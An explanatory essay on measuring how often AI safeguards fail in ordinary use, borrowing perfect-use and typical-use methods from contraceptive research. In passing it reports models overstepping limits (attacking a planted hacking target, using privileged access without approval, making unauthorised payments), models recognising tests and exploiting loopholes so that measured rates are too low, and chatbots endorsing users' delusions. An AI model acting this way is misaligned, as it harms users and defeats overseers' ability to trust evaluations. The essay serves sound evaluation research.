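# Measuring and reporting how often AI safeguards fail in ordinary use

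## What do AI safeguard tests measure, and why might ordinary use differ?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter the models' output, have AI agents ask for confirmation before they spend a user's money, and watch accounts for signs of abuse. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model, its safety tests and its safeguards. A safety case goes further by giving a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries wrote safety cases long before AI developers adopted the idea.

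Both kinds of document rest largely on prepared tests. The developer or an outside group chooses the inputs, sets up the system and collects results over days or weeks. After release, people use the system for months in ways the testers didn't choose, sometimes with settings that another company has changed, and a few of them try to make its safeguards fail. Test results, good or bad, do not give the failure rate under those conditions.

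Medical researchers distinguish efficacy, the effect of a treatment or device under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, its effect in practice. A smoke alarm may sound every time on a test bench, with a fresh battery and smoke rising straight into the sensor. But if someone at home mounts it too close to the cooker, takes the battery out after a few false alarms and forgets to put it back, the household loses most of the protection. The alarm's efficacy is unchanged, because its electronics are the same.

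Contraceptive researchers express this distinction by publishing two failure rates over a stated period, one for people who use a method correctly every time and one for everyone who uses it. Applying their method to AI safeguards is still a proposal. Some parts of it already exist, mainly in the forecasts OpenAI makes by replaying past conversations with a new model, but no known safety case includes a complete failure rate for ordinary use.

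The proposal needs three terms. The perfect-use failure rate is how often a safeguard fails when it is switched on, configured and used exactly as its maker directs. The typical-use failure rate is how often it fails in actual use, including mistakes and omissions. The stress-test failure rate is how often it fails on inputs that testers chose because they are hard or hostile. Perfect use and typical use both involve ordinary situations but differ in how people handle the safeguard. A stress test changes the situations. For example, a laboratory stress-testing a smoke alarm would burn the materials whose smoke is hardest for alarms to detect. An alarm could do badly in that test and still have an excellent record in people's homes.

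### The challenging-prompts benchmark

Many safeguard figures in current system cards are stress-test rates. One example is the first safety table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). OpenAI built the benchmark from difficult conversations like those real users have, focusing on cases its existing models did not yet handle well. The new model replies to each conversation, and a grader (a model or person that labels each output as a failure or not) checks the reply against OpenAI's content policies. The score is the share of replies that break no policy.

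GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in that release, scored 0.948 on sexual content, 0.934 on violent wrongdoing and 0.708 on gore, which correspond to failure rates of 5.2%, 6.6% and 29.2%. OpenAI states beside the table that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic", the real conversations and tasks that a released system handles. The gore result therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT produces forbidden gore in nearly three of every ten conversations that touch on the subject.

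The company tests on hard cases because models scored so close to perfect on its earlier standard tests that the results no longer distinguished between them. Testing on conversations that earlier models failed makes the scores differ again. However, these scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the benchmark contains no information about how often such conversations come up.

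The benchmark needs care even when it is used only to compare models. A set of prompts that older models failed will tend to make a newer model look better than it is, since the newer model's weak points may lie elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this effect for a related test, which uses a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to help with something it has been trained to refuse. The two older models refuse less often on that test, and the company says this is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Some of the benchmark's sets also look small. Every extremism score in the July table, and in the table of an August update, is a multiple of 1/53, which would fit a set of 53 conversations. If so, one extra failure moves the score by almost two percentage points.

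OpenAI also cautions against comparing scores between cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the July card, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with often using challenging prompts, but complains that readers frequently cannot tell whether a score is good. Developers mostly run their detailed tests only on their own models, so there are no outside results to compare against either.

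OpenAI used the benchmark again for a later model, GPT-6 Astra. The model's system card, which OpenAI published on September 3 and amended several times that month, also repeats the warning. The score is now called the "safe completion rate" and covers the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from late October, again has a section on challenging prompts.

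### Model-level and system-level results

OpenAI runs the challenging prompts on the model without the protections that surround it in the finished product. This gives a model-level result, which describes what the model produces when its training is the only safeguard. A system-level result describes what gets past all the safeguards, including the classifiers that scan conversations and block replies.

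A model can do worse on safeguard tests without users seeing more failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to the July card, reports tests of the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August. On challenging prompts about sexual content, the new version of Sol failed 8.6% of the time, up from 3.0% for the model it replaced (scores of 0.914 and 0.970). OpenAI still released the model, and pointed to an additional system-level measure that is meant to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. The table doesn't include a figure for how well that measure works, so it doesn't show whether users saw any difference.

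A sharper example comes from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks. SecureBio tested several variants of one model with different safeguards switched on. With the system-level classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading biosecurity screening. With the full production safeguards on, every variant refused every request. A system-level test alone would have missed that the early variant relied almost entirely on the classifiers, while a model-level test alone would have wrongly suggested that users could get this help freely. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task.

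Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) made the general argument for publishing both kinds of result earlier, in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They ask companies to report tests of dangerous capabilities before any safety measures are added, and then tests of whether those measures work. The first tests use a model without even refusal training, unlike OpenAI's model-level tests. They reason that a model with strong safeguards may still be dangerous if someone bypasses the safeguards or steals the model. A model that looks safe may lack the relevant skill, so its good record is little evidence that the same safeguards would work on a more capable successor.

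To show how the two results work together, Bowen and colleagues tested four models on chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be weapon maker might send. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The capability test alone would not have separated them. The exercise is only an illustration, because the models are long out of date, the team had no access to versions without safeguards, and it describes its own risk thresholds as arbitrary. The reasoning does not depend on those thresholds. The result without safeguards also provides a baseline for a failure rate, much as a contraceptive's failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many pregnancies to expect when it isn't used.

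The July card contains several of the possible combinations. Besides the benchmark, it includes forecasts for ordinary conversations and a test of the automated monitor that scans conversations about biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI built the monitor's test from borderline cases in real traffic, conversations its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples.

| Result in the GPT-5.6 card | Inputs | Level | Failures |
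|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts, sexual content (Sol) | Conversations chosen for difficulty | Model | 5.2% of replies |
| Forecast, sexual content (Sol) | Sample of past ChatGPT conversations | Model | 0.07% of replies |
| Monitor, biology | Hard and borderline cases | System | 5.2% of cases missed |
| Monitor, cybersecurity | Hard and borderline cases | System | 19.4% of cases missed |

The card's chapter on disallowed content gives no rate for ordinary conversations with every safeguard running, which is the rate that would describe what users receive. OpenAI does say it keeps monitoring these categories after launch.

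### How tests overstate failure

The first two rows of the table cover the same policy area and the same bare model, but their figures differ by a factor of about 74. Differences in grading may explain part of the gap, but most of it presumably comes from how the prompts were selected. A test made of difficult conversations leaves out the requests about recipes, spreadsheets and homework that are common in ordinary use and almost never lead a model to break a policy.

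The figures for sexual content suggest that dividing a stress-test rate by a fixed factor does not reliably give the ordinary rate. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate on challenging prompts fell from 5.6% to 5.2%, a change too small to mean much, while OpenAI's forecast for ordinary conversations rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. That rise was one of only two forecast changes that OpenAI judged unlikely to be noise.

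The August update has a discrepancy in the other direction. OpenAI simulated long conversations with users in distress and graded every reply. On self-harm, the share of replies that broke policy rose from 3.3% for the outgoing model to 9.9% for the new Sol, a statistically significant increase. The company then tried the model on live traffic, saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and promised to investigate the disparity. The simulated users may have been harsher than real ones, or the live trial may have been too small to pick up a rare failure. Until the cause is known, the simulated rate is a poor estimate of how often real users will get such replies, and the lack of an increase in live traffic is only weak reassurance.

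### How tests understate failure

Other features of a prepared test make a safeguard look better than it will be in ordinary use. For example, the testers set it up correctly. When testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had agents work in realistic email, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions that invited mistakes. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the agent when to stop and get the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 8.0% of cases with the policy and 18.8% without it. For Astra the figures were 3.0% and 3.4%. These are stress-test rates, because OpenAI made the tasks adversarial on purpose, so the relevant comparison for ordinary use is between the rates with and without the policy. Users get the policy by default, but developers who build their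 own products on these models can customise it. A test of the default policy will miss any failures caused by customising it badly.

Tests are also short. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. The private firms that attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.6 had a little over a month. Many benchmarks grade only the last reply of a conversation. OpenAI introduced its simulated conversations about mental health partly because some problems emerge only over long exchanges. A daily user gives a safeguard many more chances to fail than a benchmark does, and an attacker who learns from each refusal makes attempts that are harder to block.

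Testers look for failures they have thought of. In one of the new tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and hid an easier target in the surrounding test equipment that a well-behaved model should leave alone. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the hidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI notes that this result covers two planted targets in one unusual kind of exercise, and it amended the card in September to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. In a wider check, OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that the model still sometimes overstepped, for example by using privileged access without clear approval. Such behaviour was rare, and less common than with Sol.

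Test results can also be optimistic because of how the models themselves behave. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation gap, the difference between what tests find before release and what happens afterwards, as a growing problem. It says reliable testing before deployment has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The report warns that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed as a result, but the same behaviour would also distort a failure rate. A model that recognises a test may refuse there and comply elsewhere, and the measured rate will then be too low however carefully the testers chose their prompts.

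How far this happens in practice is uncertain, because a model can recognise a test without managing to game it. When the testing organisation Apollo Research examined GPT-5.6 Sol for deliberate underperformance, the model often reasoned about what the test was for, but in about 70% of the samples from one assessment it was completely wrong. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cites OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that a new model with the same scores as its predecessor is probably worse. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but every comparison of test scores does rely on the assumption that the test misleads by the same amount each time.

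### Why a laboratory result is not a perfect-use rate

Contraceptive trials mostly underestimate how often a method fails in ordinary use, because volunteers receive instruction and regular follow-up and so tend to use it more carefully than the public does. The same may not be true of every laboratory test of an AI safeguard, so a laboratory failure rate isn't necessarily a "perfect use" rate that typical use will exceed.

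That inference often fails for AI safeguards. The testers who produced the 29.2% figure for gore made no known configuration errors, but it is not a perfect-use rate, because the prompts were abnormally hard and the system-level safeguards were off. Typical use of ChatGPT could easily produce a much lower figure, even with errors included. Measuring a perfect-use rate would require a broad range of ordinary conversations, with every safeguard running as its maker intends. Measuring a typical-use rate would require the same range of conversations, but with the disabled settings, careless integrations and hostile users found in a real population.

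## How do researchers measure contraceptive failure in typical use?

For several decades, researchers have estimated how often contraceptives fail in ordinary use. They usually report the percentage of women who become pregnant within a year of starting a method, so that readers can compare methods over the same period. Trussell (2011), in *Contraceptive failure in the United States*, listed four quantities that would help a couple choose a method. Two are the pregnancy rates in typical use and in perfect use, and the other two help to explain the gap between those rates. One of these is the pregnancy rate in imperfect use, which covers only incorrect or inconsistent use and which researchers can break down by type of mistake to find the riskiest ones. The other is the share of use that is perfect, counted in people or in months, which shows how hard the method is to use properly.

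The difference between the imperfect-use and perfect-use rates shows how forgiving a method is, meaning how little a mistake costs. The difference between the typical-use and perfect-use rates shows how much harm mistakes do in practice, which depends both on what each mistake costs and on how often people make them. For rates per year of exposure (the time during which a pregnancy could have happened), simple arithmetic connects all four quantities. If s is the share of exposure in which use is perfect, then

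typical = s × perfect + (1 − s) × imperfect

and therefore

typical − perfect = (1 − s) × (imperfect − perfect).

Trussell's earlier book chapter, *Contraceptive Efficacy*, describes one trial in which mistakes greatly raised the risk of pregnancy and another in which they raised it much less but nearly everyone made them. In the first, the World Health Organization studied the ovulation method, in which couples avoid sex on days when the woman's cervical mucus indicates that she is fertile. Among perfect users, 3.1% became pregnant within a year, but the figure for a year of imperfect use was 86.4%, about what researchers expect with no contraception. In the second, a Los Angeles trial of the cervical cap, a barrier that covers the cervix, the corresponding figures were 6.1% and 11.9%, and only 5% of the women used the cap perfectly throughout.

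For most methods, researchers have estimated only the typical-use and perfect-use rates. A manufacturer can tell from these that mistakes cause many pregnancies, but not whether making the product easier to use would prevent more pregnancies than making it more forgiving of mistakes.

### First-year estimates

Trussell took most of the typical-use figures in the 2011 review from the 1995 and 2002 rounds of the National Survey of Family Growth, a US government survey of women aged 15 to 44. *Contraceptive Failure in the United States* (Sundaram, Vaughan and colleagues, 2017) gives new estimates from the 2006–2010 round.

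| Method | Perfect use (Trussell) | Typical use (Trussell) | Typical use (Sundaram and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 85% | 85% | not estimated |
| Withdrawal | 4% | 22% | 20% |
| Male condom | 2% | 18% | 13% |
| Pill | 0.3% | 9% | 7% |
| Injectable | 0.2% | 6% | 4% |
| Copper IUD | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1%, all IUDs and implants together |
| Implant | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1%, all IUDs and implants together |

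In Trussell's figures, the pill fails 30 times as often in typical use as in perfect use. The implant has the same failure rate in both, because the user has nothing to remember once a clinician has inserted it. The pill fails less often than the copper IUD in perfect use, but more than ten times as often in typical use. Ranking the two methods by their perfect-use rates alone would therefore give the wrong order for most people.

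The failure rate for condoms fell from 17% in 2002 to 13% in the newer survey. Sundaram and colleagues found that changes in the surveys did not account for the decline, and they could not explain it. The pill's apparent improvement is small enough that it could be due to chance, and the 1% rate for IUDs and implants has a wide margin of error. In October 2025 Chelsea Polis of the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation, and three co-authors published an updated summary of the estimates in the 22nd edition of *Contraceptive Technology*, the standard clinical handbook.

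### Survey data and unreported abortions

Researchers estimate typical-use rates from surveys because trial volunteers tend to use contraceptives more carefully than the public does. Interviewers for the national survey go through a calendar of the current year and the previous three years with each woman, recording which method she used each month and when she was pregnant.

Sundaram and colleagues divided these calendars, from 6,683 women, into 15,728 intervals of unbroken use of a single method. An interval could end with a pregnancy, a change of method, a decision to stop or the interview. The team recorded a failure if a woman kept using the method after she conceived. If she stopped in the month of conception, they recorded a failure only if she said she was still using the method when she became pregnant. They excluded the two months before each interview, when some women would have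 been pregnant without knowing it.

The survey's greatest weakness is that many women do not mention abortions. Respondents reported only 38% of the abortions that took place in 2006–2010. About half of the pregnancies that ended in abortion in 2008 began while the woman was using a contraceptive, so the survey misses many failures. To correct for this, Sundaram and colleagues replaced the survey's data on abortions that followed a contraceptive failure with figures from a separate survey of 9,493 abortion patients, scaled up to match the national total. They spread these extra failures across methods, social groups and lengths of use, but left the months of use unchanged. The correction raised the failure rates for the pill, the condom and the injectable by one to three percentage points.

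Surveys can also overstate failure rates. A woman with an unplanned pregnancy may say she was using a contraceptive when she wasn't, because this puts the blame on the product. Trussell found signs of this over-reporting in the 1995 survey. Before any correction, its first-year failure rates were 3.7% for IUDs and 2.3% for Norplant, an early implant. These were much higher than the rates in clinical trials, even though users can do very little wrong with either method.

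In the 1990s this evidence persuaded Trussell not to correct for abortions. Trussell and Vaughan (1999), in *Contraceptive Failure, Method-Related Discontinuation And Resumption of Use*, argued that the two errors would tend to cancel out, and that fixing only one would make the rates too high. Their uncorrected first-year failure rate for the condom was 9%, while a later, corrected estimate from the same survey was 18%. By 2011 Trussell was using corrected figures because he judged that the missing abortions were the larger error. Nobody has measured how much over-reporting there is, so this remains a judgement, and it may change the condom's rate by a factor of two. Anyone who tried to count AI safeguard failures from users' own reports would probably meet both errors, because people who got forbidden help from a model have little reason to report it, and people who caused a problem themselves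 have some reason to blame the product.

### Which figures are guesses

Perfect-use rates come mainly from clinical trials, but many rest on less evidence than a table of percentages suggests. Trussell calls the 4% rate for withdrawal "a guess", based on the reasoning that fluid released before ejaculation carries only a modest risk. He copied the figures for the contraceptive patch and vaginal ring from the pill's. None of 15 clinical studies of the implant had reported a pregnancy, but other reports showed that pregnancies do happen, so he "arbitrarily set" both its perfect-use and typical-use rates at 0.05%.

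The 2% estimate for condoms is based on more evidence, but it still required several assumptions. Only three trials met modern standards, and only one of those measured perfect use. In that trial, 0.7% of perfect users and 1% of all users became pregnant over six menstrual cycles. Trussell assumed that the perfect-use rate was also 70% of the overall rate in the other two trials, projected all three perfect-use rates from six cycles to a year, and took the median.

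The average failure rate in published studies of vasectomy was 0.02% in the year after the operation. Trussell considered this "undoubtedly too low", since surgeons do not like to publish their failures, and chose 0.10% instead. That figure was arbitrary, but using the published average would have meant accepting a known bias.

Even a trial that sets out to measure perfect use often has to rely on what participants report, as the Reproductive Health Access Project notes in *The Mirage of "Perfect Use"*. *Estetrol/drospirenone for combined oral contraception*, a July 2026 systematic review of a newer pill, estimated a pregnancy risk of 0.09% per cycle among women who reported taking every pill. If that risk stayed constant, it would come to about 1.2% over a year, four times Trussell's 0.3% for pills in general. The newer pill may be less effective, or some of the women may have missed pills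 without reporting it. The review also provides a rare measurement of forgiveness, which is how well a pill still prevents pregnancy when some doses are missed. The risk passed 1% per cycle only when women missed more than two hormone pills.

### The denominator error

Trial investigators have long tried to calculate perfect-use rates by sorting pregnancies into user failures, which happened in a cycle when the woman used the method wrongly, and method failures, which are all the others. In the lecture slides *Determinants of Contraceptive Failure*, Trussell explains the mistake that usually follows. If a trial covers 100 years of exposure, with 15 pregnancies in cycles of imperfect use and 5 in cycles of perfect use, the traditional calculation divides the 5 by all 100 years to get a perfect-use rate of 5 per 100 years.

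But a pregnancy can count as a failure of perfect use only if it happens during perfect use, so the denominator should include only the time people spent using the method perfectly. If 50 of the 100 years were perfect use, the correct rate is 5 pregnancies ÷ 50 years, or 10 per 100 years. The imperfect-use rate is 15 ÷ 50, or 30 per 100 years, and the two rates average to the overall rate of 20.

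The traditional calculation gives the true rate multiplied by the share of use that was perfect, so its result is too low whenever anyone makes mistakes. The harder a method is to use, the more the calculation understates the true rate. If 80 of the 100 years were perfect use, the true rate would be 6.25 per 100, not far from the traditional 5. If only 20 were, the true rate would be 25 per 100, higher than the 18.75 for imperfect use, and the trial would have found no benefit from following the instructions.

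Researchers usually can't correct the calculation afterwards, because most trials recorded how carefully a woman had used the method only for the cycles in which she became pregnant. The number of cycles of perfect use that ended without a pregnancy is therefore unknown. Trussell wrote in 2011 that virtually all published method-failure rates had this fault. Researchers can avoid it by recording the quality of use in every cycle, whether or not the woman becomes pregnant.

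An AI company could easily make the same error if it investigated every harmful output, counted those that occurred where customers had set up the safeguard correctly, and divided that count by all of its traffic. This would understate the perfect-use failure rate. To correct it, the company would also need to know how much of the traffic without failures came from correct set-ups.

### The Pearl Index

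The oldest standard measure of contraceptive failure has a different problem with its denominator. Raymond Pearl, a biologist at Johns Hopkins University, described it in 1933, and researchers now call it the Pearl Index:

Pearl Index = 1,200 × number of pregnancies ÷ months of exposure

Multiplying by 1,200 converts a rate per month into a rate per 100 years, the usual unit. Researchers who count in 28-day cycles multiply by 1,300 instead. The index can exceed 100 because it is a rate, not a percentage. If every woman in a study became pregnant in the first month, the index would be 1,200.

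The formula counts every month of exposure equally. A hundred women who use a method for one year and 25 women who use it for four years both contribute 100 years of exposure. Potter (1960) warned researchers not to read too much into comparisons of such rates in *Length of the Observation Period as a Factor Affecting the Contraceptive Failure Rate*.

An example shows why the length of a study matters. Suppose 1,000 women all start the same method. Half have a 4% risk of pregnancy each month, perhaps because they are very fertile or often forget to use it, and the other half have a 0.5% risk. These risks never change, and nobody stops except by becoming pregnant. During the first year, about 194 women in the high-risk group and 29 in the low-risk group become pregnant. That leaves 777 women at the start of the second year, of whom 39% are high-risk, down from 50%.

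| | Year one | Year two alone | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women at the start | 1,000 | 777 | 1,000 |
| Pregnancies | 223 | 146 | 369 |
| Months of exposure | 10,679 | 8,463 | 19,142 |
| Pearl Index | 25.0 | 20.7 | 23.1 |
| Share who become pregnant | 22.3% | 18.8% | 36.9% |

The index falls from 25.0 to 20.7, although the product and each woman's risk stay the same, because the women most likely to become pregnant did so early and left the study. A two-year trial would give an index of 23.1, while a one-year trial of the same product on the same kind of women would give 25.0. In real studies the decline can be steeper, because people also get better at using a method with practice.

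Mauck, Dart and colleagues (2023), in *Contraceptive efficacy should primarily be measured using life table pregnancy rates*, give an example of a short trial that makes the Pearl Index hard to interpret. The makers of Phexxi, a contraceptive gel, tested it over seven cycles, and 13.7% of users became pregnant in that time. The label also gives a Pearl Index of 27.5 per 100 woman-years, which projects the early failure rate onto a full year that the trial did not cover. The paper mistakenly says that the index would rise over time if the chance of pregnancy were the same in every cycle. It would stay level if that chance were also the same for every user.

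### The life table

A life table avoids this problem by calculating the risk separately for each month or cycle, among only the people still using the method when it begins. Mauck and colleagues illustrate the steps with invented data. Of 500 people who start the first cycle, 15 become pregnant, a risk of 3.0%. The other 485 enter the second cycle and 13 of them become pregnant, a risk of 2.7%. In the third cycle it is 10 out of 472, or 2.1%. To combine the cycles, the researcher multiplies the chances of not becoming pregnant: 0.970 × 0.973 × 0.979 = 0.924. The risk of pregnancy within three cycles is therefore 7.6%. In general, if q₁ is the risk in the first interval, q₂ the risk in the second and so on, then

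risk of failure by interval n = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ).

For the 1,000 women in the earlier example, a life table gives a risk of 22.3% within one year and 36.9% within two. The longer study reports a higher number because it covers more exposure, and each number is stated with its period. A reader can also fairly compare the one-year figure from a two-year study with the figure from a one-year study. The monthly risks still decline as the high-risk women leave, but the table shows this decline, which a single average would not.

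People also stop using a method for reasons other than pregnancy. Trussell and Vaughan estimated that 44% of women who start a reversible method give it up within a year because of something about the method. In a life table, researchers count such people as at risk of pregnancy until they stop and then drop them from the calculation, which statisticians call censoring. The resulting figure estimates how many users would become pregnant within a year if nobody stopped for any other reason.

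The answer is right only if the people who stop would have had the same risk, had they continued, as those who did. That may well be false, since someone who finds a method awkward may be more likely both to use it badly and to abandon it. Suppose that in the earlier example a tenth of the high-risk women who are not yet pregnant also stop each month, while no low-risk women do. The true answer to the hypothetical question is still 22.3%, but the life table would now give about 18%, because the remaining women are increasingly the careful or less fertile ones.

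A worse error is to keep people in the denominator after they stop using a method. Sanders, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Three-Year Contraceptive Failure Rates During the HER Salt Lake Contraceptive Initiative*, followed more than 4,000 people in Utah who received free contraceptives. Of the 1,065 who started on the pill, 20 became pregnant while using it in the first year. The paper divides 20 by 1,065 to give a failure rate of 1.9 per 100 people, but 345 of those who started stopped or switched methods during the year, and the researchers lost touch with another 99. The paper's table lists 8,006 months of pill use, which gives a rate of 3.0 pregnancies per 100 years of use, more than 50% higher.

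Regulators have not settled on one measure. An advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended life tables in 1980, and another FDA committee favoured them in 2007. But in draft guidance from 2017 and 2019, the agency asked makers of hormonal contraceptives to report the first-year Pearl Index as their main result. Mauck and colleagues want the FDA to reverse this. Two of them work for a pharmaceutical company, Daré Bioscience, but their statistical argument does not depend on their employer. The choice of measure matters little when failures are rare and every study lasts exactly a year. For the Liletta IUD, the first-year index is 0.15 and the life-table rate is 0.14%. When failures are common or studies differ in length, the choice matters a great deal. Records of AI systems in use will usually differ in length because developers release and replace models at irregular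 intervals.

### The no-method baseline

Trussell estimates that 85% of couples would conceive within a year if they used no contraception. Because some couples would not have conceived anyway, a condom failure rate of 18% does not mean that condoms prevent 82% of pregnancies.

Estimates of how many contraceptive users would conceive within a year without contraception are uncertain. Researchers cannot observe the same couples both with and without it, so they use a substitute group. Among US married couples who use no contraception but don't want a pregnancy, only about 40% conceive within a year. Many of these couples skip contraception because they know they are unlikely to conceive, so Trussell rejects that number. In populations that rarely use contraception, and among women who stop in order to have a child, about 89% conceive within a year. Trussell lowered this slightly to represent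 current contraceptive users, and calls the result a best guess.

Measured effectiveness also depends on the unit of time. Over a year, condoms in typical use reduce the share of women who become pregnant from 85% to 18%, a reduction of 79%. But the yearly figures count only a woman's first pregnancy, so they don't show how often the condom worked. In *Contraceptive Efficacy*, Trussell defines effectiveness strictly as the reduction in risk per cycle. If the risk of conceiving in each cycle is a constant c, the share of women who conceive in a year of 13 cycles is 1 − (1 − c)¹³. A yearly figure of 85% then implies a risk of 13.6% per cycle, and 18% implies 1.5%. By this measure, condoms prevent about 89% of conceptions.

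Trussell concluded that researchers should concentrate on observable pregnancy rates during use rather than on effectiveness, which they can't observe. To interpret those rates, it still helps to know how many couples would have conceived without contraception. A failure rate of 5% would be impressive if almost all of them would have conceived, but much less so among couples with low fertility.

Researchers also need the baseline to predict the risk of pregnancy when people combine two methods. Trussell's slides give a yearly risk of 0.2% for perfect use of condoms and spermicide together, compared with 2% for condoms alone and 18% for spermicide alone, assuming that the two work independently. That assumption probably fails in typical use, because people who are careless about one method tend to be careless about the other and use either both or neither.

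### A rate for a product and its users

The word "use" in "typical use" has no firm definition. In the national survey and in most trials, a woman is using a method if she considers herself to be using it. She may count as a condom user though the couple uses condoms only occasionally, or as a pill user though her supplies ran out months ago. If she then became pregnant, the pregnancy would count against the pill unless she told the interviewer she had stopped taking it. An AI developer would face a similar choice over a customer who switches a safety filter off. Counting that customer as a user of the filter raises its typical-use failure rate by including failures that would otherwise be left out.

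The definition is also less clear when people combine methods. If a woman used both the pill and condoms in a month, researchers normally count that month as pill use, because the pill is more effective. *Use of concurrent multiple methods of contraception in the United States*, a study of data from 2008 to 2015, cautions that the published failure rates for condoms and withdrawal may be imprecise as a result, since many people use them alongside a more effective method.

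Failure rates also differ widely between groups of users. Sundaram and colleagues found that 24% of condom users with incomes below the poverty line became pregnant within a year, compared with 7% of those with incomes at least twice the poverty level. The condom failure rate was 6% for married women and 24% for women living with a partner outside marriage. The condoms were presumably similar across groups, but carefulness, frequency of sex, fertility and access to supplies may all play a part, and researchers can't separate their effects using the survey.

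Typical-use failure rates also differ between countries. *Determinants of Contraceptive Failure* gives rates of 2% in France and 9% in the United States for the pill, and 3% and 18% for condoms. Trussell attributes the whole difference to how well people follow the instructions. That is hard to establish from separate studies, but trials of a single product show a similar pattern. The newer pill in the July 2026 review had a Pearl Index of 2.65 in a North American trial and 0.47 in a trial in Europe and Russia.

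Failure rates should vary much less between populations for methods that depend little on the user. *Global Contraceptive Failure Rates* (2019) pooled surveys from 15 countries, including Bangladesh, Colombia, Egypt and Kenya, and found first-year failure rates of 0.3% for implants and 1.2% for IUDs. Both rates are close to US estimates, although the populations were very different.

Circumstances can change a typical-use rate even when the product stays the same. The Utah participants received contraceptives on the day they asked for them, with free refills for three years. Even the recalculated pill rate of 3.0 per 100 years is less than half the national 7%. The participants were volunteers and the study had no matched comparison group, so the free supply may not explain all of the difference.

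Motivation also appears to matter. *Contraceptive Efficacy* describes a programme for women taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. After warnings about the danger, participants who relied on condoms became pregnant at a rate equivalent to 2.6% a year, close to the perfect-use figure. The rate for diaphragm users was equivalent to 2.1% a year, below Trussell's later perfect-use estimate of 6%. Caution alone can't explain a rate lower than the one for perfect use, and Trussell suggests that the women may also have been less fertile, had less sex or failed to report some pregnancies.

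A typical-use rate describes a product together with the people who use it and the conditions they use it in. This complicates comparisons between old and new products. Pills the FDA approved in 1982 had a Pearl Index of 0.51 in US trials, and those approved in 2013 had one of 3.19. Trussell attributes the increase to changes in the trials rather than to worse pills. Later trials used more frequent and more sensitive pregnancy tests, and the FDA had begun to require participants who were more like the general population, including more women likely to miss pills.

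One such trial randomly assigned women to a new contraceptive patch or an approved pill. The patch had a Pearl Index of 4.96, which would have looked alarming beside the older results. But the pill had a Pearl Index of 4.02 in the same trial, and the difference was not statistically significant. A pill with the same hormones and doses had a Pearl Index of 2.74 when the FDA approved it in 2008. Trussell advises companies to include an approved product in every new trial, so that both products are tested in the same population. For AI safeguards, the equivalent would be to run the old and new versions on the same traffic over the same period.

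## What counts as one failure, and how should exposure be counted?

Contraceptive researchers measure failure by comparing pregnancies with months of use. An AI safeguard has no obvious equivalent of either number. A failure could mean that a model writes something its developer forbids, that the text also gets past any filter, or that someone then uses it to do harm. Use could be counted in units as small as one reply or as large as a year of daily conversation. Developers with equally good safeguards could publish failure rates a thousand times apart because they counted different things.

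### Violations, deliveries and harms

The easiest event to count is an output that breaks the developer's policy, whether or not anyone receives it. OpenAI used this definition in July 2026 when it forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns (model replies) with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. The forecast covers the model alone, so it includes replies that a filter would have stopped. A count for the whole system would exclude those replies, and a count of harms would include only cases in which someone was later harmed.

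Harm matters most, but developers can rarely count it. OpenAI describes severe misuse as a chain of steps, so one forbidden answer about a pathogen may still leave an attacker far from having a weapon. In mental health, the cause of harm is hard to establish. As Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) point out in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, some people have delusions without ever using a chatbot, and researchers cannot yet tell which cases a chatbot caused, which it worsened, and which only coincided with its use.

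For a typical-use rate, it is most practical to count the violations that reach users. That count reflects the effect of every safeguard, and the developer already holds the records. Violations by the bare model are a poor substitute and may not even give an upper limit. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and replayed parts of the logs to a range of models. One of these, GPT-4o, had written most of the original replies. Through the developer interface, it showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a user's false belief, in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. Part of this gap exists because the team had selected harmful passages, but they also suspect that features of the finished product, such as its hidden instructions and its memory of earlier conversations,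 made the original replies worse. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that directly compares chat apps with developer interfaces, notes that researchers almost never test the apps people use.

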